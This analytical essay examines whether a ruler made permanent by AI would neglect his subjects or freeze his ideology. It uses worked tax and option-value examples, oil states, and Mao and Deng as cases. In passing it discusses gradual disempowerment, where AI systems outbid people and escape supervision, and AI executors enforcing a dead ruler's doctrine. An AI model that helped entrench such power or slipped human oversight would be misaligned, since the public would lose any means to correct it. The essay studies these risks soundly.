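80,000 Hours has estimated the risk of a related danger, a totalitarian regime that entrenches itself indefinitely. It gives a 25 per cent chance that technology will make this possible over roughly the next century, a 25 per cent chance that some leader or group will then try, and a 5 per cent chance that the attempt will succeed. Multiplied together, these come to about 0.3 per cent. The estimate appears to date from about 2024, since it refers to 76 years of Kim rule in North Korea, which began in 1948, so it predates *AI-Enabled Coups* and all the evidence from 2026.

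80,000 Hours is very unsure of all three numbers. Raising the chance that the technology arrives to 75 per cent, in light of progress since 2024, would give a result of about 0.9 per cent. The 5 per cent chance of success keeps the result low, and is based partly on an expectation that the rest of the world will resist. 80,000 Hours also treats entrenchment as all or nothing. Forethought points out that a regime could entrench itself gradually, by first securing itself for a few decades and then using that time to secure itself for a few centuries.

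In 2008, Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He put the chance at 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall in that time, and at 25 per cent if it fell to one. Caplan said these were guesses, but they show that he thought the risk depended heavily on whether a ruler still had foreign rivals.

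## What subjects are worth to a ruler when machines do the work

Suppose a school costs 100 to build and raises the taxes its pupils will later pay by 6 a year. A ruler with a discount rate of 3 per cent who expects to last twelve years values those taxes at about 53, so he does not build it. If he could never fall, he would value them at 200 and build it. Olson's hopes for long-lasting rule rest on cases like this, where the pupils grow up to earn something the ruler can tax. If machines did nine-tenths of the work the pupils would have done, the school would bring in only 0.6 a year. A ruler who could never fall would value that at 20, and would want the school for its revenue only if his discount rate were below 0.6 per cent.

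### The tax example with machines

In the earlier tax example, people produced everything. The ruler took half, spent 6.25 on public goods and left his subjects 12.5. Now let s be the share of potential output that depends on people, with machines producing the rest, and assume that what the ruler spends on his subjects raises only the part they produce. Schools and clinics come closest to this. If he spends G on them and taxes his subjects at one half, he collects s × 5√G. The last unit he spends adds s × 2.5/√G to his taxes, and he stops when it adds exactly one, which happens at

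G = (2.5 × s)².

If s is one half, the ruler spends a quarter of what he spent before, and if s is a tenth, he spends a hundredth. His subjects' after-tax income falls in the same proportion, because they have a smaller part in production and get less help with it.

Machines are a better investment for the ruler than subjects are. He has to leave a farmer part of the harvest or the farmer will work less, but he can keep everything his own machines produce. Under Olson's reciprocal rule, he therefore keeps spending on power stations and chips until the last unit spent adds one unit of output, instead of stopping when it adds two. The table assumes that machine output responds to spending as people's output does.

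| Share that depends on people (s) | Spending on people | Subjects keep | Spending on machines | Ruler keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.25 | 12.5 | 0 | 6.25 |
| 0.9 | 5.06 | 10.1 | 1 | 6.06 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 3.1 | 25 | 26.6 |
| 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.8 | 56.25 | 56.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 81 | 81.1 |

The ruler in the bottom row has an almost fully encompassing interest in the country's output because he receives nearly all of it. His investment raises output from 25 to about 162, while his subjects are left with a hundredth of what they had. None of the figures in the table depend on how long he expects to rule.

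The result assumes that spending on people helps only people, but peace, roads and a power grid also help machines. If everything the ruler paid for helped people and machines equally, he would spend about 86 when s is a tenth, and his subjects would keep about 4.6 instead of 0.125. Subjects are therefore more likely to lose their schools and clinics than their roads, although roads built for data centres may not reach their villages.

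The example also holds total potential output fixed, so machines displace people's work instead of adding to it. If machines only added output and people's work stayed as valuable, the ruler would still gain by spending 6.25 on his subjects. The bleak result requires their work to lose value in absolute terms. This could happen if machines made cloth so cheaply that a weaver's taxes bought the ruler almost nothing he wanted. Weavers and farmers could still supply one another, so their living standards might fall less than in the table if the ruler kept the peace and left them their land.

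A ruler might not leave his subjects their land. Suppose a village pays 0.1 a year in tax and its fields would bring in 3 a year under solar panels. A ruler who counts only revenue will evict the villagers, even if he wishes them no harm. Landlords in the Scottish Highlands evicted thousands of tenants in the early nineteenth century, largely because sheep brought in more rent. They did so despite having secure titles and heirs. Since a rancher may switch from cattle to wheat, Olson's comparison of a ruler to a rancher who protects his cattle gives no reason to expect that such landlords would keep their tenants.

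### The intelligence curse and gradual disempowerment

Drago and Laine (2025) call this loss of incentive the "intelligence curse" in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*. They argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes and profits and can threaten their hold on power. AI that replaced labour would end the first reason, and AI surveillance and drones would weaken the second. To the objection that parents will always want human teachers, they reply that wanting a human teacher does not pay for one, and that the state would have no financial reason to fund the school.

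They also expect competition to make generosity risky, because a state that taxed its AI companies to give everyone an income could fall behind states that did not. This would matter less to a permanent ruler with no serious foreign rival. A ruler who relied on nuclear weapons to keep stronger neighbours out might still feel that he had to put all his spare money into machines.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar outcome that nobody has to intend. It argues that states extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. As AI improves, each ministry and company has its own reasons to replace people, and those that refuse fall behind. People might end up comfortable but without influence. In the worse case, they might be unable to afford food and energy in a very rich economy because AI systems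 outbid them for land and power.

Kulveit and colleagues do not assume that the people at the top would stay in control. AI systems may work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise, and politicians may come to rely on their advice about what the law should be and even what it is. A dictator could then hold office permanently while deciding very little.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted technological progress. This is a fair criticism of a forecast that humanity will lose all its influence, but it weakens the argument about a ruler's incentives less, because those incentives change well before machines can do everything. If progress stopped when s was one half, the ruler in the example would already have cut spending on his subjects by three-quarters.

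In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, an essay without a formal model, the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) describes an outcome he calls a tail risk, meaning it is extreme but unlikely. He compares it with feudalism, which was brutal but tied lords to their peasants because lords could not grow their own food. A rich family with capable robots could produce its own food, clothes and entertainment and withdraw from society. Carvalho thinks such an elite would have no material interest in the health or welfare of everyone else and might leave them to die, or worse.

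He adds that this elite would be hard to tax. A family that switched its car factory to making robots for its own use would no longer sell anything, so the state would have no transactions to tax. By the confiscation rule, an autocrat would gain from seizing a valuable asset that yields no tax, however long he expected to rule. Permanent rule might therefore be dangerous for people who own machines as well as for those who don't, unless the ruler needed the owners' help.

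Carvalho also suggests that people's skills could collapse. A student who hears that AI writes better code than 85 per cent of competitors may decide not to learn to code, and younger students then have fewer skilled people to learn from. The ruler could speed this up by spending less on people. If s fell from 0.5 to 0.4, he would cut that spending from 1.56 to 1, leaving the next generation less skilled and pushing s down further.

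### What oil states show

Some rulers already receive most of their income from something other than their subjects' work. Political scientists call a country that lives mainly on payments for a resource such as oil a rentier state. Many of them think such countries tend to have worse governments and poorer people than they otherwise would, which is known as the resource curse. The Intelligence Curse draws a comparison with rentier states, which it says build what they need to get the oil to port and have little reason to educate their people.

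The comparison with oil states may understate the problem. Oil rulers still need some workers, officials and soldiers, and they have a reason to develop other industries because they know that the wells will run dry or that customers may stop buying. An AI economy might not need human workers, officials or soldiers at all, and it would not run out as oil does.

Most comparisons between countries find that resource income goes with worse health and education, but this is weaker evidence for the curse than it seems. As Eibl and Hertog (2023) point out in *From Rents to Welfare*, these studies usually compare countries with the same income per head, although oil itself raises income. Suppose that oil raises a country's income from 4,000 to 12,000 dollars a head and reduces child deaths from 80 to 50 per thousand births. If countries that reached 12,000 without oil have 20 deaths per thousand,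 the comparison will make oil look responsible for 30 extra deaths per thousand when it prevented 30. A few studies that avoid this mistake find that resources improve people's lives.

Researchers also disagree about whether oil helps dictators stay in power. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo argued in 2011 that oil had no reliable long-run effect on whether countries were democratic. Critics replied that oil did have an effect, but only after governments took over the oil income that foreign companies had kept.

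Averages also hide large differences. Eibl and Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both had resource income slightly above 8,000 dollars per head a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, while the president's small circle kept the oil money.

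Eibl and Hertog argue that oil rulers provide generous welfare when they fear that an organised mass movement will take over the central government. Sultan Qaboos of Oman overthrew his father in 1970, during a rebellion whose Marxist leaders wanted to bring down the Gulf monarchies. He spent oil money on public services to win people away from the rebels. Plots among insiders do not lead to generous welfare, because the ruler can buy off a few people directly. Nor do separatist movements, because better public services seldom satisfy people who want their own state.

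They tested this across many countries, using oil states that faced no such movement to estimate what would have happened without one in the states that did. Secondary school enrolment was about 15 percentage points higher than estimated in the fifteen years after a threat began, and health care and education became more equal. The results for primary schools were mixed. In countries without oil, similar threats brought no clear improvement, presumably because their rulers could not afford both soldiers and schools.

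If this is right, Oman offers little reassurance about permanent AI-backed rule. Oil made welfare affordable, but the sultan's government provided it only because it was threatened, and a ruler who could not fall would face no threat. Eibl and Hertog add that welfare programmes usually last because cutting them gives opponents a cause to rally around. Permanent rule would remove that protection too. But a ruler with nothing to fear would also lose one reason to neglect the population, since some oil rulers keep their people uneducated to prevent them from organising.

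Norway got good results in a different way. It was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil, and its voters could insist on a share. Drago and Laine conclude that democracy is probably necessary for escaping the intelligence curse, and permanent rule excludes democracy.

### What generosity would cost

Rulers may provide for people they neither need nor fear. Many people give to charity, look after pets and would rather see others thrive than suffer, as long as they give up little. A king who doubled his peasants' income would have had to give up his palaces, but a permanent ruler backed by AGI and an enormous machine economy might do the same for his subjects without noticing the expense.

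The tax example shows how rich a ruler would have to be. Suppose he gives his subjects a fixed share of what he keeps, purely out of goodwill. The table shows how much they would have in total if people did all the work, if machines did most of it (s is 0.1), and if machines then produced ten times as much for the same spending. In the last case he would also gain by spending more on machines, so what he keeps would rise a hundredfold.

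| Share he gives away | People do all the work (he keeps 6.25) | Machines do most of it (he keeps 81) | Machines become far more productive (he keeps 8,100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 per cent | 12.6 | 0.9 | 81 |
| 10 per cent | 13.1 | 8.2 | 810 |

With great abundance, a ruler who gives away only 1 per cent makes his subjects more than six times as rich as they were when he needed them. The danger is in the middle column, where he no longer has a reason to invest in his subjects but is not yet rich enough for slight goodwill to make up for it. He would have to become about fifteen times richer before a gift of 1 per cent restored what they had lost. Anyone who argues that abundance will take care of everyone therefore has to explain how quickly it would follow the loss of work, and who would feed people in the meantime.

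One per cent may also be too hopeful. In 2024 the main donor governments gave about a third of one per cent of their national income in foreign aid. Rulers may care more about their own people than voters care about foreigners, but some care less. Equatorial Guinea's president, for example, could have saved many children with a small part of his oil income.

If a ruler's reign is permanent, cheap gifts to his subjects may not stay cheap. A population that grows by 1 per cent a year becomes about 20,000 times larger in a thousand years. A ruler who lasted that long would eventually have to limit births, let his subjects become poorer, or find a great deal more land and energy. The Intelligence Curse makes a similar reply to the abundance argument. It accepts that abundance would cushion people, but says neither greed nor competition has "any intrinsic stopping point". A ruler who wants to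 settle other planets or fill the desert with data centres can use any amount of energy, and he could always cut his subjects' share.

### The ruler's character

Dependence on subjects has also given rulers reasons to be cruel. Leopold II's agents in the Congo took hostages and mutilated people because he wanted rubber and only forced labour would produce enough. Russian nobles kept their serfs because free workers would have cost them money. A ruler whose machines did the work would have no such motive. Some of the worst disasters under dictators have come from bad information, as when Chinese officials reported grain that did not exist during Mao's famine. Honest AI advisers might prevent such disasters.

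Optimists go further and argue that secure power could make a ruler a better person. On this view, people who compete for power become suspicious and ruthless because losing may mean prison or death. A ruler nobody could harm would not need to be either. Over decades, he could safely listen to criticism, ask an AI for the truth and gradually become kinder, since most people care at least a little about others and would rather be loved than hated.

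The argument rests on a real difference between a permanent ruler and every past dictator, but each step is uncertain. Comfort can make people complacent, and many change their views only when circumstances force them to. Nobody could make this ruler hear an argument he disliked, and he could tell his AI to flatter him. Even honest advice from the AI would depend on the outlook of whoever trained it. He might still care intensely about his reputation, as many rich and safe people do, and censor his subjects to protect it. The fight for absolute power may also favour ruthless people, so he would probably be more ruthless than most.

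No ruler has ever been entirely safe, so history cannot show whether complete security would make a ruler govern better. The nearest evidence suggests it would not, since long-serving dictators tend to govern worse as the years pass, but those dictators still had enemies and flatterers.

A ruler's character would matter far more when machines do most of the work than it did under Olson's bandits. In the table, when people do all the work, a ruler who gives away a tenth of his surplus leaves his subjects only 5 per cent better off than one who gives nothing, because both rulers need the harvest and protect it. When machines do most of the work, the same generosity makes the subjects more than sixty times better off. Olson's theory was attractive because it implied that even a thoroughly selfish ruler would treat his subjects tolerably. Without subjects' work to tax, a selfish ruler might merely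 ignore them, and one who enjoyed humiliating people could do so without losing revenue.

### How much rulers still need people

No economy was near the bottom row of the first table in 2026. According to Kulveit and colleagues, labour has received about 60 per cent of American national income for more than a century, and more recent estimates are nearer 55 per cent. Economists disagree about how to measure this share, so the gap does not by itself show that AI has begun to displace people.

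Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, company taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of Norway's revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. If AI companies came to supply a comparable share in a country without oil, its government would have begun to depend on machines as oil states depend on oil. Drago and Laine expect people to keep some manual work while robots lag behind, so the change could come in stages.

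These figures measure the present, but a ruler deciding whether to build a school has to consider the next few decades. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people and companies have less reason to invest in skills they expect machines to replace, and a ruler likewise has less reason to invest in such skills among his subjects. Suppose the ruler who cannot fall is considering the school while his subjects still do all the work, but expects machines to replace its pupils in fifteen years. The extra taxes are then worth about 72 to him, less than the 100 the school costs. He will build it for revenue only if he expects the pupils' work to keep its value for at least 24 years, so a long horizon could lead him to neglect his subjects' education while he still depends on them.

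## Whether a secure ruler would freeze the regime or its ideology

A permanent ruler could still change his policies. He might decide against building a school, for example, and then build it ten years later.

Guaranteed tenure itself freezes the regime, because only the ruler could change who rules or by what procedure. As king of Bhutan, Jigme Singye Wangchuck insisted on democracy when many of his subjects would have preferred to keep royal rule, and he abdicated in 2006, before the country's first parliamentary elections. A permanent ruler could do the same, unless he had given up the power to do so.

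A ruler who had made his rule permanent would have to decide separately to freeze the regime's ideology. Forethought describes institutions whose values only certain people's decisions can change. Permanent rule would work this way by default, because the ruler could change the doctrine whenever he changed his mind. To freeze it, he would have to give up that freedom, and rulers have usually wanted to bind the future when they expected someone else to be in charge.

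### Tying a successor's hands

Strategic entrenchment means using power today to limit what a successor can do. *Why a Stubborn Conservative would Run a Deficit* (Persson and Svensson, 1989) models a conservative government that wants little public spending and knows its successor will want more. The conservatives can cut taxes, borrow to cover the gap, and leave their successors a debt that makes high spending harder. Spending then ends up between the levels the two governments would choose if each held power throughout. If the conservatives are more stubborn than their successors, meaning roughly that they are less willing to compromise on the level of spending, they borrow more than they would if they expected to stay in power.

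In Alesina and Tabellini's *A Positive Theory of Fiscal Deficits and Government Debt* (1990), the parties disagree about what to buy. Suppose a government cares only about defence and its rival only about schools. Revenue is 100 in each of two years, borrowing carries no interest, and the benefit of spending grows with its square root, so each extra unit helps less than the one before. A government that is sure of re-election spends 100 on defence each year. It does best by borrowing 22 against next year's revenue if its chance of re-election is 80 per cent, and 60 if its chance is 50 per cent. It borrows because any money it leaves for next year may go to schools, not because it is short-sighted. Alesina and Tabellini likewise found that debt is larger the less likely a government is to win again and the further apart the parties are.

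The political scientist Terry Moe applied similar reasoning to government agencies. According to de Figueiredo's working paper *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* (2001), Moe argued that a group in power knows its opponents may one day run the agencies it creates. It therefore writes detailed rules into law, hires professionals who will defend their independence, and limits political oversight, even though this makes the agency harder for the group itself to direct. Moe thought this method suited the United States, where several bodies can block a new law, so opponents struggle to repeal an old one. In a parliamentary system, the next majority can repeal it.

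De Figueiredo's 2002 version narrows the claim. Where few bodies can block a law, rivals are most likely to cooperate when elections are most uncertain, presumably because each expects to need the other's restraint soon. Where many bodies can, only groups with poor electoral prospects protect their policies in this way. De Figueiredo concluded that the conditions for such protection are rare.

A dying autocrat resembles the group with poor prospects, since he will never return to office and benefit from his successor's restraint. But he cannot protect his policies by statute, as American politicians can, because the next absolute ruler can ignore any law he leaves behind. Autocrats have therefore mostly tried to preserve their policies by choosing heirs who agree with them. An AI that carried out a ruler's wishes after his death would be more effective, but a ruler who expected to remain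 in power would have less use for it.

### What an open choice is worth

Suppose a ruler believes in collective farming and gives it a 70 per cent chance of working. If it works, the policy is worth 10 to him. If it fails, keeping it is worth 2 and switching is worth 6. If he locks the doctrine in now, so that every later ruler has to follow it, its expected value to him is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, whoever rules.

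He could instead wait to see whether collective farming works. If he is still deciding policy when the results come in, he will keep it if it works and drop it if it fails, which is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8 to him. If a rival is deciding by then, the rival will follow his own doctrine, which is worth only 3 to the ruler.

The gap of 1.2 between 8.8 and 7.6 is the option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. The ruler gains it only if he is still there to make the choice. If p is the chance that he is, staying flexible is worth 3 + 5.8p. This exceeds 7.6 when p is above about 79 per cent, and when p is lower he locks the doctrine in.

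If the results take ten years, a 79 per cent chance of still being the one who decides corresponds to a hazard of about 2.3 per cent a year. A ruler whom AI protected from everything except ageing had a hazard of about 2.1 per cent in the earlier table, so he would only just prefer to wait. If the results took 25 years, his chance of still being the one who decides would be about 59 per cent, and he would lock the doctrine in. A ruler who could neither fall nor die would wait in both cases.

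A ruler's confidence in his doctrine also matters. If he is 90 per cent sure of it, he values locking it in at 9.2 and staying flexible at 9.6 if he is still the one deciding, so he locks it in unless his chance of still deciding is above about 94 per cent. A fanatic will therefore try to lock in his doctrine even when he is only slightly insecure. But a ruler who is certain to remain in charge gains nothing by locking it in, however confident he is. If he is completely sure of his doctrine, he is indifferent between the two.

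An AI executor would also let a mortal ruler do what his predecessors could not, which is to keep the doctrine open while he lived and order the executor to freeze it when he died. The table compares the three policies for the ruler who is 70 per cent confident, assuming that he loses power only by dying and that the executor is reliable.

| Chance that he is still deciding | Lock in now | Stay flexible | Stay flexible, freeze at death |
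|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.6 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| 90% | 7.6 | 8.2 | 8.7 |
| 79% | 7.6 | 7.6 | 8.5 |
| 50% | 7.6 | 5.9 | 8.2 |

Freezing at death is never worse than the other two, so a ruler with a reliable executor would have no reason to freeze a doctrine early and more reason to freeze it at death. An executor that could judge new evidence as the ruler would have might do better still, because it could drop a failed doctrine after his death. But a ruler who feared that his executor would drift might prefer a fixed doctrine, since an inspector can check more easily whether a system follows a rule than whether it has good judgement.

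Security would also weaken the usual reason for policing what subjects believe. Authoritarian governments restrict ideas because ideas can turn soldiers, officials and crowds against them. Forethought expects such disloyalty to matter much less once loyal AI does everything essential, because people who lost faith in the regime could no longer threaten it. It also says that almost nobody may want to build an institution whose goals its founders could not later change.

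### Reasons to freeze a doctrine anyway

The example assumes that the ruler will want the same things in ten years as he does now, but he may doubt that. Suppose that each year there is a 1 per cent chance that flattery, illness or a persuasive adviser will turn him into someone whose choices he would now value at 3. After 24 years, the chance that this has not happened falls just below 79 per cent. By the arithmetic of the example, he should then lock the doctrine in even though nobody can remove him. The longer he lives, the more likely such a change becomes.

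A ruler who distrusts his later self should still welcome a change of mind caused by evidence, such as the failure of collective farming. Forethought suggests that an institution could resist all change except from a few sources its founders endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. A ruler could allow himself to abandon the doctrine after a bad harvest but not after a speech by a charming minister. Such a rule would be hard to write for arguments he has never heard, because a good argument and a clever manipulation can both persuade him.

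The philosopher William MacAskill made the danger of value lock-in widely known in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), which argues that people in power have often tried to make their own values last, partly by suppressing the alternatives. One example is ancient China, where many schools of thought competed until the Qin conquest in 221 BC. The Qin suppressed the rivals of their own school. Confucianism then won official favour under the Han dynasty and kept it, with interruptions, into the early twentieth century. It outlasted many dynasties, so an ideology can last far longer than the regimes that support it.

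In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill wrote that people may one day be able to change their own beliefs and desires directly. A zealous ruler could then make himself incapable of doubt, which would freeze his ideology for as long as he ruled, without any law or executor to preserve it.

A ruler's claim to office can also rest on a doctrine. A cleric who governs in the name of a faith, or a general secretary who governs in the name of a revolution, weakens that claim if he abandons the doctrine. Permanent AI-backed rule would seem to remove this reason to keep the doctrine, since machines can keep a ruler in power whether or not his subjects accept his claim. But if engineers had built the machines to obey the guardian of the revolution, the machines might stop obeying a ruler who gave the revolution up, so he might have to keep the doctrine to retain control of his army.

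Cost has limited earlier attempts to bind the future, but Forethought argues that great wealth could remove this limit. Suppose that the watching, testing and copying needed to freeze a doctrine cost 60 a year. The ruler in the earlier example who kept 81 would spend about three-quarters of his income on this, while one who kept 8,100 would spend less than 1 per cent. Once a ruler has all the luxuries he can enjoy, he loses little by spending the rest on making his beliefs last. The motive is stronger in a ruler who cares about the distant future as much as the present and wants as much as possible of something, such as worshippers of his god on every planet that people can reach. Almost everything he wants depends on who controls resources later.

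Freezing could also happen gradually, without a single decision. A ruler could first make society stable in general, then choose his doctrine later and become surer of it over centuries. He might start only because he wanted to stay alive. If AI greatly sped up research and politics, wars and upheavals that now come once in a generation might come every few months, and a ruler who wanted a quiet old age would need far stronger institutions than rulers have now. Forethought points out that once he had built those institutions, making them last much longer might take little extra effort.

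A long reign also makes a freeze more likely, because the ruler must choose flexibility every year but can freeze his doctrine irreversibly with one decision. Suppose he has a one in 200 chance each year of freezing it, perhaps in a mood of religious certainty or after a fright. The chance that he has done so is then about 63 per cent after 200 years and more than 99 per cent after 1,000. Option value may keep the yearly chance low, but over a very long reign a freeze is likely unless that chance is close to zero.

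An ideology freeze could also be a by-product of protecting the regime. Forethought thinks it possible, though unlikely, that some AI systems would remain loyal only if they never encountered certain information or arguments. A ruler who depended on such systems would have to stop people from inventing or spreading those arguments. He might ban whole areas of philosophy even if he did not care what his subjects believed.

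How many rulers would want to freeze an ideology depends on how many care about one. Thorsen judged that most dictators were not mainly self-interested, but found that personalist dictators, who concentrate power in themselves, tended to have the weakest convictions. One of her case studies, Sani Abacha of Nigeria, stole enormous sums from the state and showed few signs of conviction after his first year, so he would have had little ideology to freeze. A ruler with a private machine army would hold more personal power than any of these dictators. If he were the same sort of person, greed or vanity would be a likelier motive than doctrine. But strong believers also win power, and one with such an army would be enough to freeze an ideology.

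### A doctrine that lasts by default

A doctrine could also last for centuries without anyone deciding that it should. The philosopher Toby Ord defines lock-in as making key aspects of the future almost impossible to change. By that definition, a stubborn ruler who is free to change his mind has not locked anything in. Forethought instead uses the term when the future becomes far more predictable. That would include a ruler who could change course but almost certainly never will, and his subjects would notice little difference between him and a ruler who couldn't.

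Several past causes of doctrinal change would no longer affect such a ruler. One is the death of older leaders, whose successors grew up in different times. Another is new technology, which favours some values over others. Farming probably made people more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped spread Protestantism. These changes happened partly because the groups that adopted the new ways gained power at others' expense. Forethought argues that no such group could overtake a power that already dominated everyone else. The doctrine would then change only if something changed the ruler's mind, which depends on what people tell him.

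In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) model how a rational dictator can lose access to good advice. An adviser receives a signal about whether the dictator is vulnerable. A dictator who learns he is vulnerable can take a burdensome precaution and survive. But the adviser can falsely assure him that he is safe, let him fall, and collect a reward from the opposition. A capable adviser is more dangerous because he knows when a betrayal will succeed.

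Suppose the dictator has an even chance of being vulnerable, a loyal adviser earns 1, and an adviser caught lying loses 3. An adviser whose signal is right 60% of the time will lie only if the opposition offers more than about 3.7, while one whose signal is right 90% of the time will lie for anything above about 1.4. A dictator with a lot to lose therefore prefers the less accurate adviser, who is harder to bribe.

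Killing opponents makes losing power more dangerous for the dictator, as in *The Killing Game*, so he chooses even less capable people, who make bad decisions more likely. Egorov and Sonin call the result a degenerate autocracy and say the dictator lives in an "informational bubble". They think the bubble also affects decisions unrelated to coups, because the same poor advisers help him choose wars and economic policies. Their examples include Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait and Mao's Great Leap Forward, the campaign of forced industrialisation and collective farming that caused the famine.

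Guaranteed tenure should weaken this mechanism. If the dictator's chance of being vulnerable fell from one in two to one in a hundred, the adviser who is right nine times in ten would lie only for a reward above 45. The dictator could then safely hire the best people available. This conclusion follows from Egorov and Sonin's formula, though they do not draw it.

However, advisers in the model lie only to bring the dictator down. Real officials also lie to please him or to keep their jobs, and a dictator's security does not remove those motives and may strengthen them. An official who tells a mortal ruler that a policy is failing may lose his post, but he can hope that the next ruler will restore him. Deng Xiaoping lost his posts twice under Mao and returned to lead the country. Under a permanent ruler, an official who lost his post could hope only for that ruler's forgiveness.

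AI advisers would have no careers to protect, so they might report errors that officials hide. But *Spirals of Delusion*, a 2022 Foreign Affairs article by Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace, argues that machine learning can reinforce an autocrat's mistakes, because an autocracy lacks the free press and open criticism that would correct them. For example, if police have mostly arrested members of one minority, a system trained on the arrests could mark that minority as disloyal. The police would then search its neighbourhoods more often, make more arrests there and give the system more evidence for its error. Similarly, people who know that a machine reads their messages will write that they are content, and the machine will report that they are.

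Their argument applies most directly to systems that learn from what people do and say under surveillance. A more capable system might correct for the effects of fear and censorship, as a foreign historian does when reading a regime's newspapers, and it could compare reported harvests with satellite images. But the ruler would still have to want these corrections. If he rewarded engineers for building a system that agreed with him, he might sincerely believe that its answers were impartial.

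A ruler also needs money to keep following a doctrine that fails. Thorsen contrasts two leaders of Tanzania. Foreign donors gave Julius Nyerere so much aid without conditions that he could pursue his socialist beliefs with few constraints. His successor, Ali Hassan Mwinyi, inherited a ruined economy and had to accept aid on the donors' terms, so his own beliefs mattered little. A ruler with a huge machine economy would be in Nyerere's position permanently, because he could keep funding a policy even if it failed his subjects every year.

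### Mao's last years and Deng's reforms

Mao's conduct in old age fits the case for strategic entrenchment. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had denounced Stalin in 1956, three years after Stalin died, and Mao feared that his own successors would abandon his revolution in the same way. In July 1964, when Mao was 70, the Chinese party published an attack on Khrushchev that called for training millions of successors to carry on the revolution. Two years later Mao began the Cultural Revolution, in which he turned students and then the army against much of his own party, partly to remove leaders he expected to change course.

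Mao could not bind his successors by law, so he tried to choose people who agreed with him. In 1975 he wanted Deng to oversee a party resolution declaring the Cultural Revolution mostly a success. Deng declined, and lost his posts the following April. Mao chose the little-known Hua Guofeng instead, and died on 9 September 1976. Within a month, Hua arrested the radicals most committed to Mao's late policies, including Mao's widow.

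Hua then tried to freeze the doctrine himself. In February 1977 the main party newspapers announced that the country would uphold whatever decisions Mao had made and follow whatever instructions he had given. Hua's claim to lead rested almost entirely on Mao having chosen him, so he had reason to insist that Mao had been right. Deng had the opposite interest, because one of Mao's decisions had been to dismiss him. Deng's allies argued in 1978 that practice was the only test of truth, and by the end of that year he was the most powerful man in the party.

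Comparing Hua with Deng somewhat supports the view that security makes a leader more flexible. Hua had few allies and held to Mao's words, while Deng had decades of connections in the army and party and was secure enough to drop them. But Deng also believed less in the policies he was dropping, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of his security from the effect of his opinions.

Deng was 74 in 1978, older than Mao had been at the start of the Cultural Revolution, and he tried to bind his successors too. In March 1979 he declared that no one could question the party's leadership, the socialist road, the dictatorship of the proletariat, or Marxism-Leninism and Mao Zedong Thought. In 1992 he said that the party's basic line of reform should stay in place for a hundred years. But he left much of the content open, and officials tried out household farming and special economic zones in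 a few places and extended what worked. In effect, he tried to freeze the regime and let much of its ideology change, while keeping its old language. In June 1981 the party formally judged that Mao's achievements outweighed his errors, because its right to rule depended on him and it could hardly disown him.

The lock-in example fits Mao and Deng reasonably well if Deng was less sure of himself. A ruler who gives his doctrine an even chance of working values locking it in at 6 and staying flexible at 8. He will wait even if his chance of still being in charge later is only a little above 60 per cent. Mao seems to have had far fewer doubts, so he would have needed to be nearly certain of staying in charge before he chose to wait.

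Fear of his successors does not explain Mao's earlier mistakes. In July 1959, when he was 65 and dominated the party, the defence minister Peng Dehuai sent him a private letter criticising the Great Leap Forward. Mao had already begun to moderate the campaign, but he took the letter as an attack, dismissed Peng, and launched a drive against officials who shared Peng's doubts. Officials became afraid to report problems, local leaders kept demanding grain that peasants did not have, and the famine peaked in 1960. For a time nobody could safely argue for changing the policy, even though no one had decided to freeze it.

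It is hard to say whether guaranteed tenure would have helped. Peng commanded the army and Mao suspected a plot, so if nobody could have removed Mao, he might have read the letter as advice. But he also had his reputation to defend, and might have resented the letter just as much. The leaders' meeting at the mountain resort of Lushan is evidence for the informational bubble, but it does not show how much of the bubble came from fear of losing power.

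Mao could change his mind when he faced a serious threat from abroad. After Chinese and Soviet troops fought on their border in 1969, he sought better relations with the United States, which his party had treated as its chief enemy for two decades, and he received President Nixon in February 1972. A permanent ruler with no dangerous foreign rivals would lack this reason to reconsider. Mao kept collective agriculture, which no foreign threat pressed him to abandon, until he died.

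As China dropped collective farming, its grain harvest rose from about 305 million tonnes in 1978 to 407 million in 1984. The economist Justin Yifu Lin later attributed nearly half of the growth in crop output over those years to the switch to household farming. The example counts only the value to the ruler, which is 3 for a rival's decision and 8.8 for staying flexible. Peasants gained most when somebody other than Mao made the decision. If Mao had been certain of ruling for ever, he would have had no successors to fear and perhaps no reason to start the Cultural Revolution, but the farmers would have had to wait for him to give up collective farming himself.
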